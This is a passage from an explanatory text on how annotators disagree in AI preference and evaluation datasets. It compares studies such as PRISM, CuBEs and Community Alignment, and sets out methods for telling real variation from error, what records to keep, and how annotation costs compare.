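People can also agree that an error exists but disagree about how much it matters. To check the *ExCAM* data, three annotators reviewed 80 English examples where a language model had inserted cultural errors. All three found an error that was at least partly valid in 93.8% of the examples, and two of the three did in the rest.

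Annotators agreed less with the model about severity. A majority of them considered its label reasonable in 96% of the cases it had labeled "major", but in only 51% of those it had labeled "minor". These figures compare people with a model, so they don't show that the annotators disagreed with each other. The instructions left severity to the annotators' personal judgment, and they tended to find cultural errors more serious than the model did. *ExCAM* calls severity potentially subjective, uses the presence of an error as its main test, and evaluates severity separately.

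A specification should put the question "Does the message contain something most people in Osaka would consider a breach of etiquette?" before "How much would it bother you?"

### Agreement within and between countries

Annotators' cultural backgrounds may explain some of their disagreements. For *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) recruited 60 people, five for each of 12 countries. Each person read 31 short conversations and said whether the AI showed a particular behavior fully, partly or not at all. The behaviors included political bias, stereotyping and encouraging delusions.

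In one conversation, a user from the Philippines asks for help keeping a log about *usog*, a folk belief that a stranger's greeting can make a child ill. The AI rejects the belief and gives medical explanations, but agrees to record the stranger's visit alongside the symptoms. Annotators can agree on what the AI wrote and still disagree about whether keeping the log supports the belief.

The conversations tested 11 questions, such as whether presenting both sides of an issue always makes a response balanced. Only one question got the same majority answer in all 12 countries. Countries disagreed, for example, about whether a response that invoked a stereotype showed stereotyping. Annotators from Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria tended to say it did, while majorities elsewhere said it did so only partly or not at all.

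But people from the same country often disagreed too. The weighted kappa within countries was 0.28 overall:

| Country | Kappa among its five annotators |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.54 |
| Egypt | 0.52 |
| United States | 0.36 |
| Germany | 0.20 |
| India | 0.13 |
| France | 0.10 |

A single "French answer" would therefore misrepresent the French annotators, who agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict. It is also hard to tell how much of the difference between countries comes from the annotators, because Ayad and colleagues had a language model write a different version of each conversation for each country's annotators. A better design would give everyone a shared set of conversations as well as a local set. Differences on the shared set would reflect the annotators, apart from chance.

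### Collecting judgments from many groups

Several larger projects have tried to record whose judgments they collect. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links 8,011 conversations with 21 language models to detailed profiles of the 1,500 participants, who were born in 75 countries. The participants included samples from the United States and the United Kingdom that roughly matched each country's census, but all participants spoke English, and the group as a whole was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

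Participants first completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI. Then most held six conversations: two on any topic, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. After the opening message, they saw up to four responses from different models and rated each with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. The instructions were descriptive because they gave no guidelines on what made a response good.

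The survey shows a clear difference between objective and subjective qualities. Participants rated the importance of each quality on a hidden scale from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Reflecting the participant's values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. People therefore disagree about whether value alignment matters, as well as about which values a model should have. The survey doesn't show that they would agree on whether a given response is factual. The importance people gave to a quality was also only weakly related to how they rated it in conversation.

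PRISM has two limitations for studying tone. Participants wrote their own messages, so different people rarely judged the same response, and a difference between two groups' scores may partly reflect what each group chose to talk about. The team also told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, so that length wouldn't influence the scores. The word limit removes much of the variation in verbosity, which was the most common cause of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

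In 2023, Google researchers published DICES, a dataset for comparing people's judgments of the same text. Large, demographically varied panels rated the same chatbot conversations for safety, and the dataset keeps their individual ratings.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset draws on a wide range of people and has more than one person judge some of the same items. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, so about 5,000 people judged responses to each one. For each request, they chose between four responses in their own language. One was a model's default answer. The team prepared the other three, so that two expressed opposite values and the third balanced them.

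Most of the requests tested one of two contrasts from a long-running international survey of values: tradition and religion versus secular reasoning, or economic and physical security versus individual self-expression. As an example of the first, someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might want a reply that draws on their faith or one that doesn't mention religion.

People's choices varied widely within every country. Overall, they clustered around the balanced responses, but a substantial share of participants in each country preferred each combination of values. The 21 models tested were much more alike. Their answers in English leaned almost entirely toward secular reasoning and self-expression, and covered only 41% of the participants' preference scores.

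Annotators can only choose from the responses they see. When the team sampled four responses from the same model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a response with traditional values, and 30% contained one that emphasized security. Asking the model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. The same problem could affect tone. If every message to the landlord is friendly, annotators who would have preferred a formal one can't show it, and the panel will seem to agree more than it does.

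The team used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, and annotators explained 44% of their choices. Ten judgments are enough to show that people disagree about a response, but they give only a rough estimate of the split.

### Objections to grouping annotators

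Country is a crude proxy for culture because, as Ayad and colleagues acknowledge, class, gender, religion and ethnicity also shape how people judge behavior. Panels from two countries can also differ in ways that have little to do with the countries. In *JuICE*, 13 of the 14 Bangladeshi annotators were men, nine of the ten Koreans were women, and most people in both panels were under 25. A difference between these panels might therefore reflect gender rather than country, and neither panel can represent older people in its country.

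It helps to choose annotator groups by traits relevant to the criterion. For the message to Osaka, experience writing to Japanese landlords is more relevant than nationality. A Brazilian who has rented in Osaka for ten years may know the local norms better than a Japanese student who has always lived with her parents in Sapporo.

Members of the same group also disagree with each other, even when groups differ on average. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another prefer the formal message. Two people from the same group will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and two people from different groups 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The 20-point gap could matter a lot to a developer choosing a default tone for each group. But group membership only weakly predicts which message a person prefers, so a group's majority view shouldn't replace its members' individual answers.

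Results from small groups are also unstable. If 70% of people in each of 12 countries would answer yes to a question, a random panel of five from each country would have a yes majority 84% of the time. All 12 panels would agree on only about 12% of such questions, even though the countries didn't differ. In *CuBEs*, one question in 11 produced a unanimous result. Its majorities are probably somewhat steadier than in this example, because annotators judged about three conversations for each question, but the same five people judged all of them. Chance could therefore account for a good part of the apparent difference between countries.

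Even PRISM has few people in many groups when a developer divides it by country. The American and British samples include at least 300 people each, which leaves at most 900 for the 33 studies in other countries, or fewer than 30 per study on average. A developer needs nearly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 60% and 40% on a single message. Dividing people by age and gender as well makes the groups even smaller.

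None of this justifies pooling everyone and forgetting who they were, since that hides real differences along with the doubtful ones. A developer can instead give each group's share with its margin of error, and pull the estimates for small groups toward the overall result. One simple formula is

adjusted share = (n × group share + k × overall share)/(n + k)

where n is the number of people in the group and k determines how strongly the overall result counts. Suppose four out of five Ugandan annotators find a message too casual, compared with half of the whole panel. With k = 20, the adjusted share is 56% instead of 80%. If 80 out of 100 Ugandans had said so, it would be 75%. The developer should choose k by looking at how much groups really differ on other messages, using a small k if the differences are large. If nobody has collected enough data to choose it sensibly, the developer should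 recruit more people before giving the group a tone of its own.

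## Telling real variation from error and unclear wording

Once a specification marks a criterion as variable, disagreement about it no longer triggers a correction, so bad labels can pass as differences in taste. Suppose ten annotators answer the question "Is message B too formal?" about the very formal message to the landlord in Osaka, and five say yes. Any one of those votes could have at least six explanations:

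| Explanation | How the annotator came to say yes |
|---|---|
| Carelessness | She read only the greeting, or clicked the wrong button |
| Missing context | She assumed that the tenant and the landlord were old friends |
| Vague wording | She didn't know how formal is "too" formal, so she drew a line herself |
| Another reading of a word | She took "formal" to mean cold, while her colleagues took it to mean polite |
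| No real opinion | She didn't mind either way, but the form required an answer |
| A real difference of view | She understood the message and the question, and finds the message too stiff |

Only the last is variation the developer wants to keep. A single disagreement between annotators can also have several causes, as many in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 did.

Vague wording and different readings are easy to confuse. An annotator who has to invent her own threshold may set it differently next week. An annotator who takes "formal" to mean cold will probably answer the same way every time because the question is clear to her, so asking her again won't reveal the misunderstanding.

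The pattern of votes sometimes shows which boundary between labels is unclear. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), two groups of five professional designers judged AI-generated posters, logos and other graphics, and marked each image as having no hallucination, a minor one or a major one. Alpha for these labels was only 0.14 in one group and 0.17 in the other. The designers split only between "no" and "minor" on more than half of the images, and only between "minor" and "major" on 5%. Part of this difference is because major hallucinations were rarer, but the obvious first repair would be to define "minor" more clearly.

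### Finding an unstable criterion

*Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find such trouble spots before choosing final labels. It requires several annotators to answer a yes-or-no question about each criterion for each item.

The developer first chooses a threshold, t, and keeps only the items on which at least t annotators said yes. Without this step, a criterion for a rare problem looks clear because everyone agrees that most items don't have the problem. The developer then counts how the votes on the remaining items split. With five annotators, a 3–2 split in either direction is a near tie.

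Finally, the developer measures how often two criteria apply to the same items. The directed overlap from criterion q to criterion r is

overlap(q → r) = (items kept for both q and r)/(items kept for q)

It can differ greatly from the overlap in the other direction, because the denominator changes.

For example, suppose five annotators check 200 messages to landlords:

| Yes votes | "Gives the wrong moving date" | "Is too familiar" |
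|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 messages | 150 messages |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 13 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 35 | 10 |

With t = 1, the developer keeps 50 messages for each criterion. Near ties make up 6% of them for the moving date and 50% for familiarity. If the developer had kept all 200 messages, the figure for familiarity would have been only 12.5%. For comparison, five people tossing coins would produce near ties on about 65% of the messages with at least one yes.

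The threshold affects the result. With t = 2, the eight messages with a single yes drop out, and the share of near ties for familiarity rises to 25 of 42, or 60%. Developers should therefore compare criteria at the same threshold, and preferably try more than one.

Suppose a third criterion, "contains slang", gets at least one yes on 20 messages, and 18 of them are among the 50 flagged for familiarity. Then 90% of the messages flagged for slang are also flagged for familiarity, but only 36% of the messages flagged for familiarity are also flagged for slang. Annotators who complain about familiarity are mostly reacting to something other than slang, perhaps first names or jokes, and the developer should read those messages to find out what. If a reward counts both criteria, it will penalize most slang twice.

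These figures show where annotators disagree but not why. The 25 near ties on familiarity could come from any of the six explanations. The vote counts also don't show who voted which way, so in a run of 3–2 votes, the same three people could be objecting every time, or a different three each time.

### The case study on commercial documents

Rair and colleagues tried the method on 4,699 sentences, mostly in French, from brochures, offers and other commercial documents. Experts in procurement had written nine criteria for why a sentence might persuade a company to buy something. Five language models served as the annotators, with t = 1. These were the three least stable criteria and the one with the most unanimous votes:

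| Criterion | Sentences with at least one yes | Near ties | Unanimous yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory requirement | 482 | 38.2% | 20.1% |
| User well-being | 458 | 35.8% | 15.9% |
| Reputation and recognition | 826 | 34.0% | 13.7% |
| Perceived quality | 1,130 | 23.3% | 44.9% |

The same three criteria had the most near ties at stricter thresholds. Rair and colleagues suspect that "mandatory" was unclear because it could mean required by law, by contract or by the way a business operates. Quality may have been easier to judge because sellers tend to announce it with words like "premium".

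Overlap was a different problem, because the experts wanted each sentence in a single category, but 44.6% of the sentences that met any criterion met criteria from two or three categories. Annotators can agree that "This runs 10× faster and feels intuitive" is a claim of both better performance and a better user experience, and still put it in different categories. Better definitions won't fix that, so the specification has to set which category takes priority or let annotators choose both.

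Five human experts then sorted 389 of the sentences into categories. Among sentences that met any criterion, they split between performance and user experience on 37.5%, compared with 15–17% for each of the other two pairs of categories. Performance and user experience also overlapped most in the models' answers, which is good evidence that people and models both have trouble separating these two categories. But the experts chose categories rather than answering the nine questions, so the study didn't directly test whether people find "mandatory requirement" as unstable as the models did.

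The team also tried to repair "Reputation and recognition", a criterion that combined a generally positive image with certificates and awards, which anyone can check. The experts gave certificates and awards their own criterion and merged positive image with perceived quality. The new certificates and awards criterion had near ties on 28.6% of its sentences, compared with 34.0% for the original, but it applied to only 84 sentences. Near ties on perceived quality rose from 23.3% before the merger to 32.0% after it, so the revision had moved much of the instability to a different criterion. Developers who split a mixed criterion should therefore test all the new parts, including any they have merged with other criteria.

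A near tie can mean that a criterion needs a better definition or that annotators legitimately differ. Rair and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't distinguish between the two, which is its main limit.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

An annotator's own answers can provide evidence missing from a vote count. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, sort responses into four types. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion. A *constructed preference* is formed on the spot from whatever the annotator happens to notice. A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing task. The fourth type is a *genuine preference*, which may still be unsettled.

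The idea of non-attitudes comes from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated on several political issues. Many respondents seemed to answer without having a view.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency: asking the same question again later, rewording it without changing its meaning, showing the responses in a different order, and comparing answers to related items. They associate answers that change over time mainly with non-attitudes, and answers that change with the wording mainly with constructed preferences. None of these tests would detect an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" while her colleagues take it to mean "informative". Detecting that requires interviews or an analysis of whether particular items work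 differently for different groups.

The team applied the first test to PRISM. It found 44 cases in which a participant had given the same model's identical response to an identical prompt scores at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by type:

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 |
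| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection isn't a good person | 63, 85 |

The table covers only contradictory scores, so its 57% figure for non-attitudes doesn't apply to all annotations. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They thought greetings and thanks gave people nothing to have a preference about, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 contradictions on such exchanges as non-attitudes.

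Some of the contradictions may also arise because PRISM participants often scored a response alongside others. A plain greeting may seem fine next to a broken reply but dull next to a friendlier one. Matching the prompt and the response doesn't ensure that the participant saw them in the same context.

For the wording test, the team compared each person's ratings of similar requests in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. In three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it.

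It is debatable whether the requests were equivalent. In one pair, the first asked how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the second asked for "detailed steps" without that limit. On this pair, 22.2% of people gave ratings that differed by more than 30 points, compared with 5% on a pair of harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Some people who appeared to be reacting to superficial wording may have noticed a difference in meaning.

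In four other pairs, the researchers thought one request was clearly worse, for example because it asked for more graphic cruelty to an animal. In these pairs, 7.9% of ratings reversed that order by more than 15 points. These reversals are harder to explain as reasonable readings, although a single researcher had decided which request was worse.

### What filtering inconsistent annotators does

The most striking result in the paper is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The measure of inconsistency was a ratio:

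inconsistency = (variance of a person's ratings within a theme)/(average variance of random groups of her ratings)

A theme is a type of harm, such as privacy violations. A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary about as much within a theme as they do across randomly chosen requests.

The variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme doesn't measure repeat consistency, because the requests in a theme are different. Suppose one annotator gives 5 to a question about how schools store pupils' records and 95 to a request for help stealing them, while another gives both 80. The first annotator's ratings vary more, but she may be better at telling a harmless request from a dangerous one. Comparing each person with her own usual variance allows for people who use more of the scale, but doesn't solve this problem.

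The more consistent half of the annotators also rated harm 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the labels toward permissiveness, so it won't average out like random noise. That may be right, but a filter that removes the more permissive annotators could also remove a legitimate view. The 18.6% shows that the choice of annotators matters a great deal, but not that filtering improved the labels.

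A simulation in the paper supports this more cautious reading. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per request and compared their majority verdict with the full pool's. The verdict flipped on 17 requests when they drew only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve a reward model.

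### Does inconsistency mean that there is no preference?

People who change their answers may have a weak preference, may have reconsidered, or may use the scale loosely. For example, someone might score message A at 70 and message B at 50, then score them at 90 and 65 a month later. Both scores rose by at least 15 points, but the person preferred A both times. For preference data, it makes more sense to check whether the order changed than whether the scores did.

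Even a real preference can produce many reversals. If an annotator chooses A with probability p each time, and her choices are independent, the chance that she gives the same answer twice is

p² + (1 − p)²

An annotator who prefers A 75% of the time has a 62.5% chance of giving the same answer when an item is repeated, compared with 50% for one who guesses. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a preference of this strength can be worth training on. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, which is enough to spot someone whose answers are close to random when the other annotators are nearly always consistent. But over 20 repeats, an annotator with the weak preference would give 12.5 matching answers on average and a guesser would give 10, a difference of only about one standard error.

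Pooling 50 annotators gives 1,000 repeats, enough to make the difference between 62.5% and 50% clear. But a pooled figure of 62.5% could mean either that everyone has a 75% preference or that a quarter of the annotators have firm views while the rest guess. Only more repeats from each person would distinguish the two.

Consistent choices don't prove that an annotator prefers one response to the other. An annotator who always picks the response on the left will choose the same response each time a pair is repeated, unless the order is swapped.

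Having annotators rate the same texts again can also reduce disagreement. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three people rated how subjective 1,000 texts were, from 0 to 100. Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again, including 220 that had sharply divided the annotators. In the first round, no two annotators' ratings of these texts had a correlation above 0.24. In the second, the correlation between the two who returned was 0.68, which was higher than the correlation between each person's own first and second ratings (0.58 and 0.42).

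Much of the original disagreement was therefore temporary. But the team had selected most of the texts because their first ratings were far apart, and some of those gaps would have been due to chance. Gaps chosen for being large tend to shrink when the texts are rated again, even if nobody has become more careful. A developer who wants to measure real improvement should have a random sample re-rated as well as the disputed items. The Estonian study included only 30 texts with low or moderate disagreement for comparison.

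Asking annotators how sure they are seems to be a poor substitute for repetition. In the same study, annotators' stated confidence had a correlation of only −0.09 with how much they disagreed. One annotator suggested as a cause that, after several subjective texts in a row, she may have started looking for signs of objectivity in the next one, perhaps without noticing while she was rating.

### Asking for reasons

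Annotators' explanations can distinguish causes of disagreement that look identical in the votes. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-round method that uses them. In the first round, four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false or left it open. They wrote an explanation for each label, 1,933 in all. In the second round, each annotator judged whether every explanation, including their own, made sense for its label.

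The team counted a label as an error if annotators no longer accepted their own reasons for it. If they still accepted those reasons, the label could count as real variation, even when most people had chosen a different one.

The method would also help with tone. An annotator who writes "Too formal, because they've known each other for years" is assuming something the request doesn't support, while one who writes "Too formal, because I'd feel silly sending it" is giving a reason the developer can't correct. Colleagues reviewing these explanations should judge whether the reason fits the message and the question, not whether they share the annotator's taste.

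Explanations can also mislead, because an articulate annotator can invent a good reason for a careless click, while someone with a firm preference may struggle to say more than "it sounds wrong". If an explanation is poor, reviewers should therefore ask the annotator another question before deleting the label.

### Clues from reading and from patterns of agreement

Another way to look for carelessness is to track how annotators read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text so that annotators had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. Their dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 preference pairs with three annotators each, and agreement (alpha) was 0.25.

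Annotators who went back to a section were more likely to agree with each other. Those who moved back and forth between the two responses were more likely to disagree, as were slower readers, although the difference in speed was small (338 milliseconds per word against 315). Annotators read almost the same share of the words whether they agreed or not. This suggests that skipping text wasn't the main cause of disagreement, but the team had already removed the trials in which someone read less than a tenth of the words.

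These are only associations, since slow reading may reflect a difficult choice, a distracted annotator or a close interest in the text. Reading data could help a developer choose which labels to check again, but deleting a label because its annotator read slowly would be a mistake.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses several such clues to argue that disagreement among its annotators was real. Seven students compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories, and their average alpha was just 0.07. The students worked at a steady pace, and removing any one of them changed the overall result by at most 4.1 percentage points. For six of the seven, at least one specific judgment, such as which story was more engaging, matched their overall preference well, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.83.

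This makes random clicking unlikely for most students, but it doesn't show that they had stable tastes. A student who picked a favorite on a whim and then favored it on the other questions would also have a high kappa. The form had no option for a tie, so students with no preference may have appeared to have one. Asking the students to judge some pairs again would have been a stronger test.

A single person can also make a whole panel look divided. In the *TASTE* study, designers ranked images from four AI models on nine criteria. Among those who judged aesthetics, the same designer was in the most-disagreeing pair on all five criteria, from color harmony to typography. Among those who judged how well images matched their descriptions, one designer was in the most-disagreeing pair on three of the four criteria. Each criterion had its own 80 prompts, so a few odd images can't explain the pattern.

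Five designers form ten pairs, and each designer is in four of them. If four designers agree with each other at 0.30 and the fifth has zero agreement with each of them, the average falls to 0.18. One outlier can therefore lower agreement on every criterion even when all the criteria are clear. Zhu and colleagues recommend giving the outlier less weight or collecting a second round of judgments, rather than excluding her. The second round is better for a variable criterion, because a designer who repeats her rankings probably has an unusual taste, and giving her less weight would hide that taste.

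Zhu and colleagues also looked for opposing factions among the designers. They checked how often the majority preferred one image to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Random rankings would produce such a cycle for about 21% of prompts, but the observed rates were 6% to 15%. They conclude that the designers shared a weak common taste and weren't divided into factions.

But the test can't rule out two factions. If three designers always rank the images A, B, C, D and the other two always rank them B, A, D, C, the majority follows the first three and no cycle appears. A more direct check would be to find which designers agree with each other on one half of the prompts, then see whether the same designers agree on the other half.

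### A procedure for a disputed item

The order of the tests matters, because repeating an unclear question only measures how consistently people answer an unclear question. For message B, which five out of ten annotators called too formal, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. **Ask everyone for a reason.** All ten annotators reread the message and explain their answers without seeing the votes. This can rule out wrong clicks and obvious misreadings. Asking only one side would correct mistakes in only one direction. If a "yes" came from someone who had been looking at another message, the vote becomes 4–6.
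2. **Supply the missing context.** If some of the explanations mention an old friendship, the developer adds that the tenant and the landlord have never met, and asks again. A split that remains can't be due to that assumption, though it may be due to another one.
3. **Fix the wording.** Annotators say in their own words what "too formal" means. The developer then writes a clearer question, such as "Is this message more formal than you would want to send to a landlord you had never met?", and tries it on new annotators as well, since the original ones may stick to their earlier answers. This can rule out the particular misunderstandings that the new wording addresses. If near ties are common across the whole criterion, the developer should revise the criterion before spending more time on one message.
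4. **Repeat the question later.** The developer adds an "I don't mind" option and, for comparisons, swaps the order of the responses. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. Across a panel, this can rule out guessing and a habit of choosing one side as the main explanations. A single changed answer says little about the person who gave it.
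5. **Look at the same people's answers to other messages.** If those who find B too formal also tend to object to other formal messages, chance is an unlikely explanation. A shared misreading would produce the same pattern, so the developer should compare it with the reasons from the first step.
6. **Keep the remaining split.** The developer treats it as real variation for now, and reopens it if an annotator later points out an assumption or a second meaning that everyone had missed.

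If the criterion is convergent, the developer can stop after the third step and send any remaining disagreement to an adjudicator. For either kind of criterion, it is worth putting a few undisputed items through the same steps, because annotators who agree may all have made the same unstated assumption, such as picturing an old friend.

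## What the dataset has to record

Many of the checks on a disputed message work only if the developer knows who gave each answer and which question they saw, but an ordinary preference dataset records neither.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict how annotators disagree. Its four datasets share one format, in which each item lists every annotator's answer beside an identifier such as A812, followed by a single "hard" label and the label distribution. Annotators' age, gender and other background details are in a separate file. This format works well when annotators answer one question per item, but a specification that mixes convergent and variable criteria needs more fields.

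### The record for one pair

Take messages A and B to the landlord in Osaka. Suppose B gives 31 March as the moving date and also proposes 28 March for an inspection of the flat. The record starts with the fields that every criterion shares:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | 0417 |
| Prompt | The user's full request |
| Responses | The full text of A and B, and the model that wrote each |
| Specification | Version 1.2 |

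Each criterion then has its own entry. This is the one for the moving date in message B:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Moving date (convergent) |
| Instruction shown | "Does the message give 31 March as the moving date? Answer from the text alone. If it gives two different dates, answer no." |
| Declared target | Lower end of alpha's confidence interval at least 0.8; annotators catch at least 90% of planted wrong dates and pass at least 95% of right ones |
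| Original votes | P07: yes. P31: no |
| Evidence | "I will be moving out on 31 March." "Would 28 March suit you for the inspection?" |
| Adjudication | P02 decided "yes" on 14 May without seeing the votes, because 28 March isn't a moving date |
| Final label | Yes |

Message B does contain two different dates, so P31 wasn't careless. The instruction is at fault and should say "two different moving dates". Once version 1.3 makes that change, the developer can use the version number and the original votes to find earlier items that need another look. The final label alone wouldn't show the problem. For the word limit, the entry records the counting program's name and its result, 78, instead of votes.

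The entry for tone compares the two messages:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Tone (variable) |
| Instruction shown | "Suppose you rented this flat and had never met the landlord. Going by tone alone, which message would you rather send?" |
| Possible answers | A, B, "I'd be equally happy to send either", "I have no opinion" |
| Declared target | Ten annotators per pair; chance-corrected repeat consistency of at least 0.6 across the panel |
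| Individual answers | A: P03, P11, P19, P40. B: P08, P22, P27. Either: P15, P33. No opinion: P29 |
| Order shown | A first for P03, P08, P15, P19 and P29; B first for the others |
| Repeated answers | Two weeks later, P11 chose A again and P22 switched from B to "either" |
| Final label | None |

The numbers in the two targets are only examples. The developer should write down the actual targets before collecting the labels, so that nobody can lower them afterwards to fit the results.

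Each annotator keeps the same pseudonym, such as P03, throughout the dataset, so the developer can check whether P08, P22 and P27 also prefer formal messages elsewhere.

Identifiers also prevent overconfidence when a developer uses the labels to compare AI models. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated two models, randomly changed 30% of one model's responses, and tested whether human labels could show that it was worse. With 5,000 judgments drawn from DICES, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they ignored that the same people had judged many conversations, and 0.045 when they accounted for it. (A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large.) On a dataset of social media comments, accounting for repeat annotators raised the number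 of judgments needed on some measures from 500 to 2,500.

### Ties and missing opinions

Without a separate answer for ties, users of a dataset can easily mistake disagreements for ties. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues let annotators answer "Neither response is valid" but not that two responses were equally good. The published scores of 0, which stand for "A = B", therefore come from averaging opposed votes.

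Indifference is useful to record for a variable criterion, but few datasets of human preferences let annotators express it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) suggests this is because such an answer seems to provide no useful information about the two responses. P15 and P33 would happily send either message, so the choice of tone doesn't matter much to them. P29 has no opinion, perhaps because she has never written to a landlord. If the form had forced all three to choose, the result could have been anything from 7–3 in favor of A to 6–4 in favor of B.

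### How many annotators each criterion needs

Two annotators are usually enough for a convergent criterion, with a third to settle conflicts. If the annotators often disagree, collecting more votes is a poor use of money. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) recommends that developers spend their resources on clearer items and better instructions when they can reasonably assume a single true answer.

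A variable criterion needs more people, and ten is a reasonable start. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used 3,113 sentence pairs, for each of which 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli trained a small language model on the answers of between 3 and 100 people per pair. Using ten people's answers gave 87–95% of the possible improvement over majority labels in predicting the full label distribution. Learning which pairs divided people most took 20 to 50 people's answers per pair. Kohli expects the exact numbers to differ for other tasks, which may well include judging tone. With ten annotators, the share for any single message also remains very uncertain.

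For a fixed budget, a larger overlap means fewer items. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) presents a framework for choosing between more overlap and more items. The best choice depends on what the developer wants to measure. In the simulations by Pandita and colleagues on social media comments, measures based on the majority label gave the clearest results with one annotator per comment, while three of the four measures that used the whole label distribution did best with 10 to 40. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result that, under certain assumptions about comparing two options, a large enough budget is better spent on new items than on more labels for the same ones. This is a good argument against high overlap on convergent criteria, but a weaker one for tone, where the differences between people are part of what the developer wants to know.

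The effect on cost is large. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of responses, and assume the following:

- Each pair needs four answers on convergent criteria (whether each response is accurate and whether each follows the instructions) and two on variable criteria (which has the better tone and which has the better level of detail).
- A convergent answer takes 2.4 minutes. This is the pace of 25 judgments an hour that *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether language models are fair, uses for its budget.
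- A variable answer takes one minute, and annotators earn $15 an hour. Both figures come from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project on learning from human feedback, which paid $0.25 per comparison.
- Two annotators disagree on 10% of the convergent answers, about the rate that Peng and colleagues found. The third person takes twice as long because she has to go back to the evidence.
- In the cheaper plan, ten people answer the variable questions for a random sample of 2,000 pairs.

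A convergent answer then costs $0.60, a variable one $0.25 and a third opinion $1.20.

| | Ten annotators on everything | Overlap set by criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent answers | 400,000 ($240,000) | 80,000 ($48,000) |
| Third opinions | None | 4,000 ($4,800) |
| Variable answers | 200,000 ($50,000) | 40,000 ($10,000) |
| **Total** | **600,000 ($290,000)** | **124,000 ($62,800)** |

The second plan costs 22% as much as the first. Most of the saving comes from not paying ten people to check the same facts. Even if ten people answered the variable questions for all 10,000 pairs, the total would be only $102,800.

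The comparison doesn't depend much on the assumed speeds. If every first answer took one minute and every third opinion took two, the totals would be $150,000 and $32,000, nearly the same ratio. If 30% of the convergent answers had conflicts instead of 10%, the second plan would cost $72,400.

The table leaves out recruitment, training, planted errors and repeated questions, and specialists charge far more than $15 an hour. The saving is also somewhat smaller than the table shows, because an annotator who answers all six questions in one sitting reads the messages only once. The second plan leaves 8,000 pairs without tone labels, which is fine for learning how people divide over formality in general but gives a reward model for tone fewer training examples.

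The developer might want to choose the 2,000 pairs by predicted disagreement. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more annotators to items likely to divide people and fewer to the rest. However, the models in that study often underestimated disagreement on items where annotators took opposing sides, so a developer who relied on such predictions could miss the most divisive messages.

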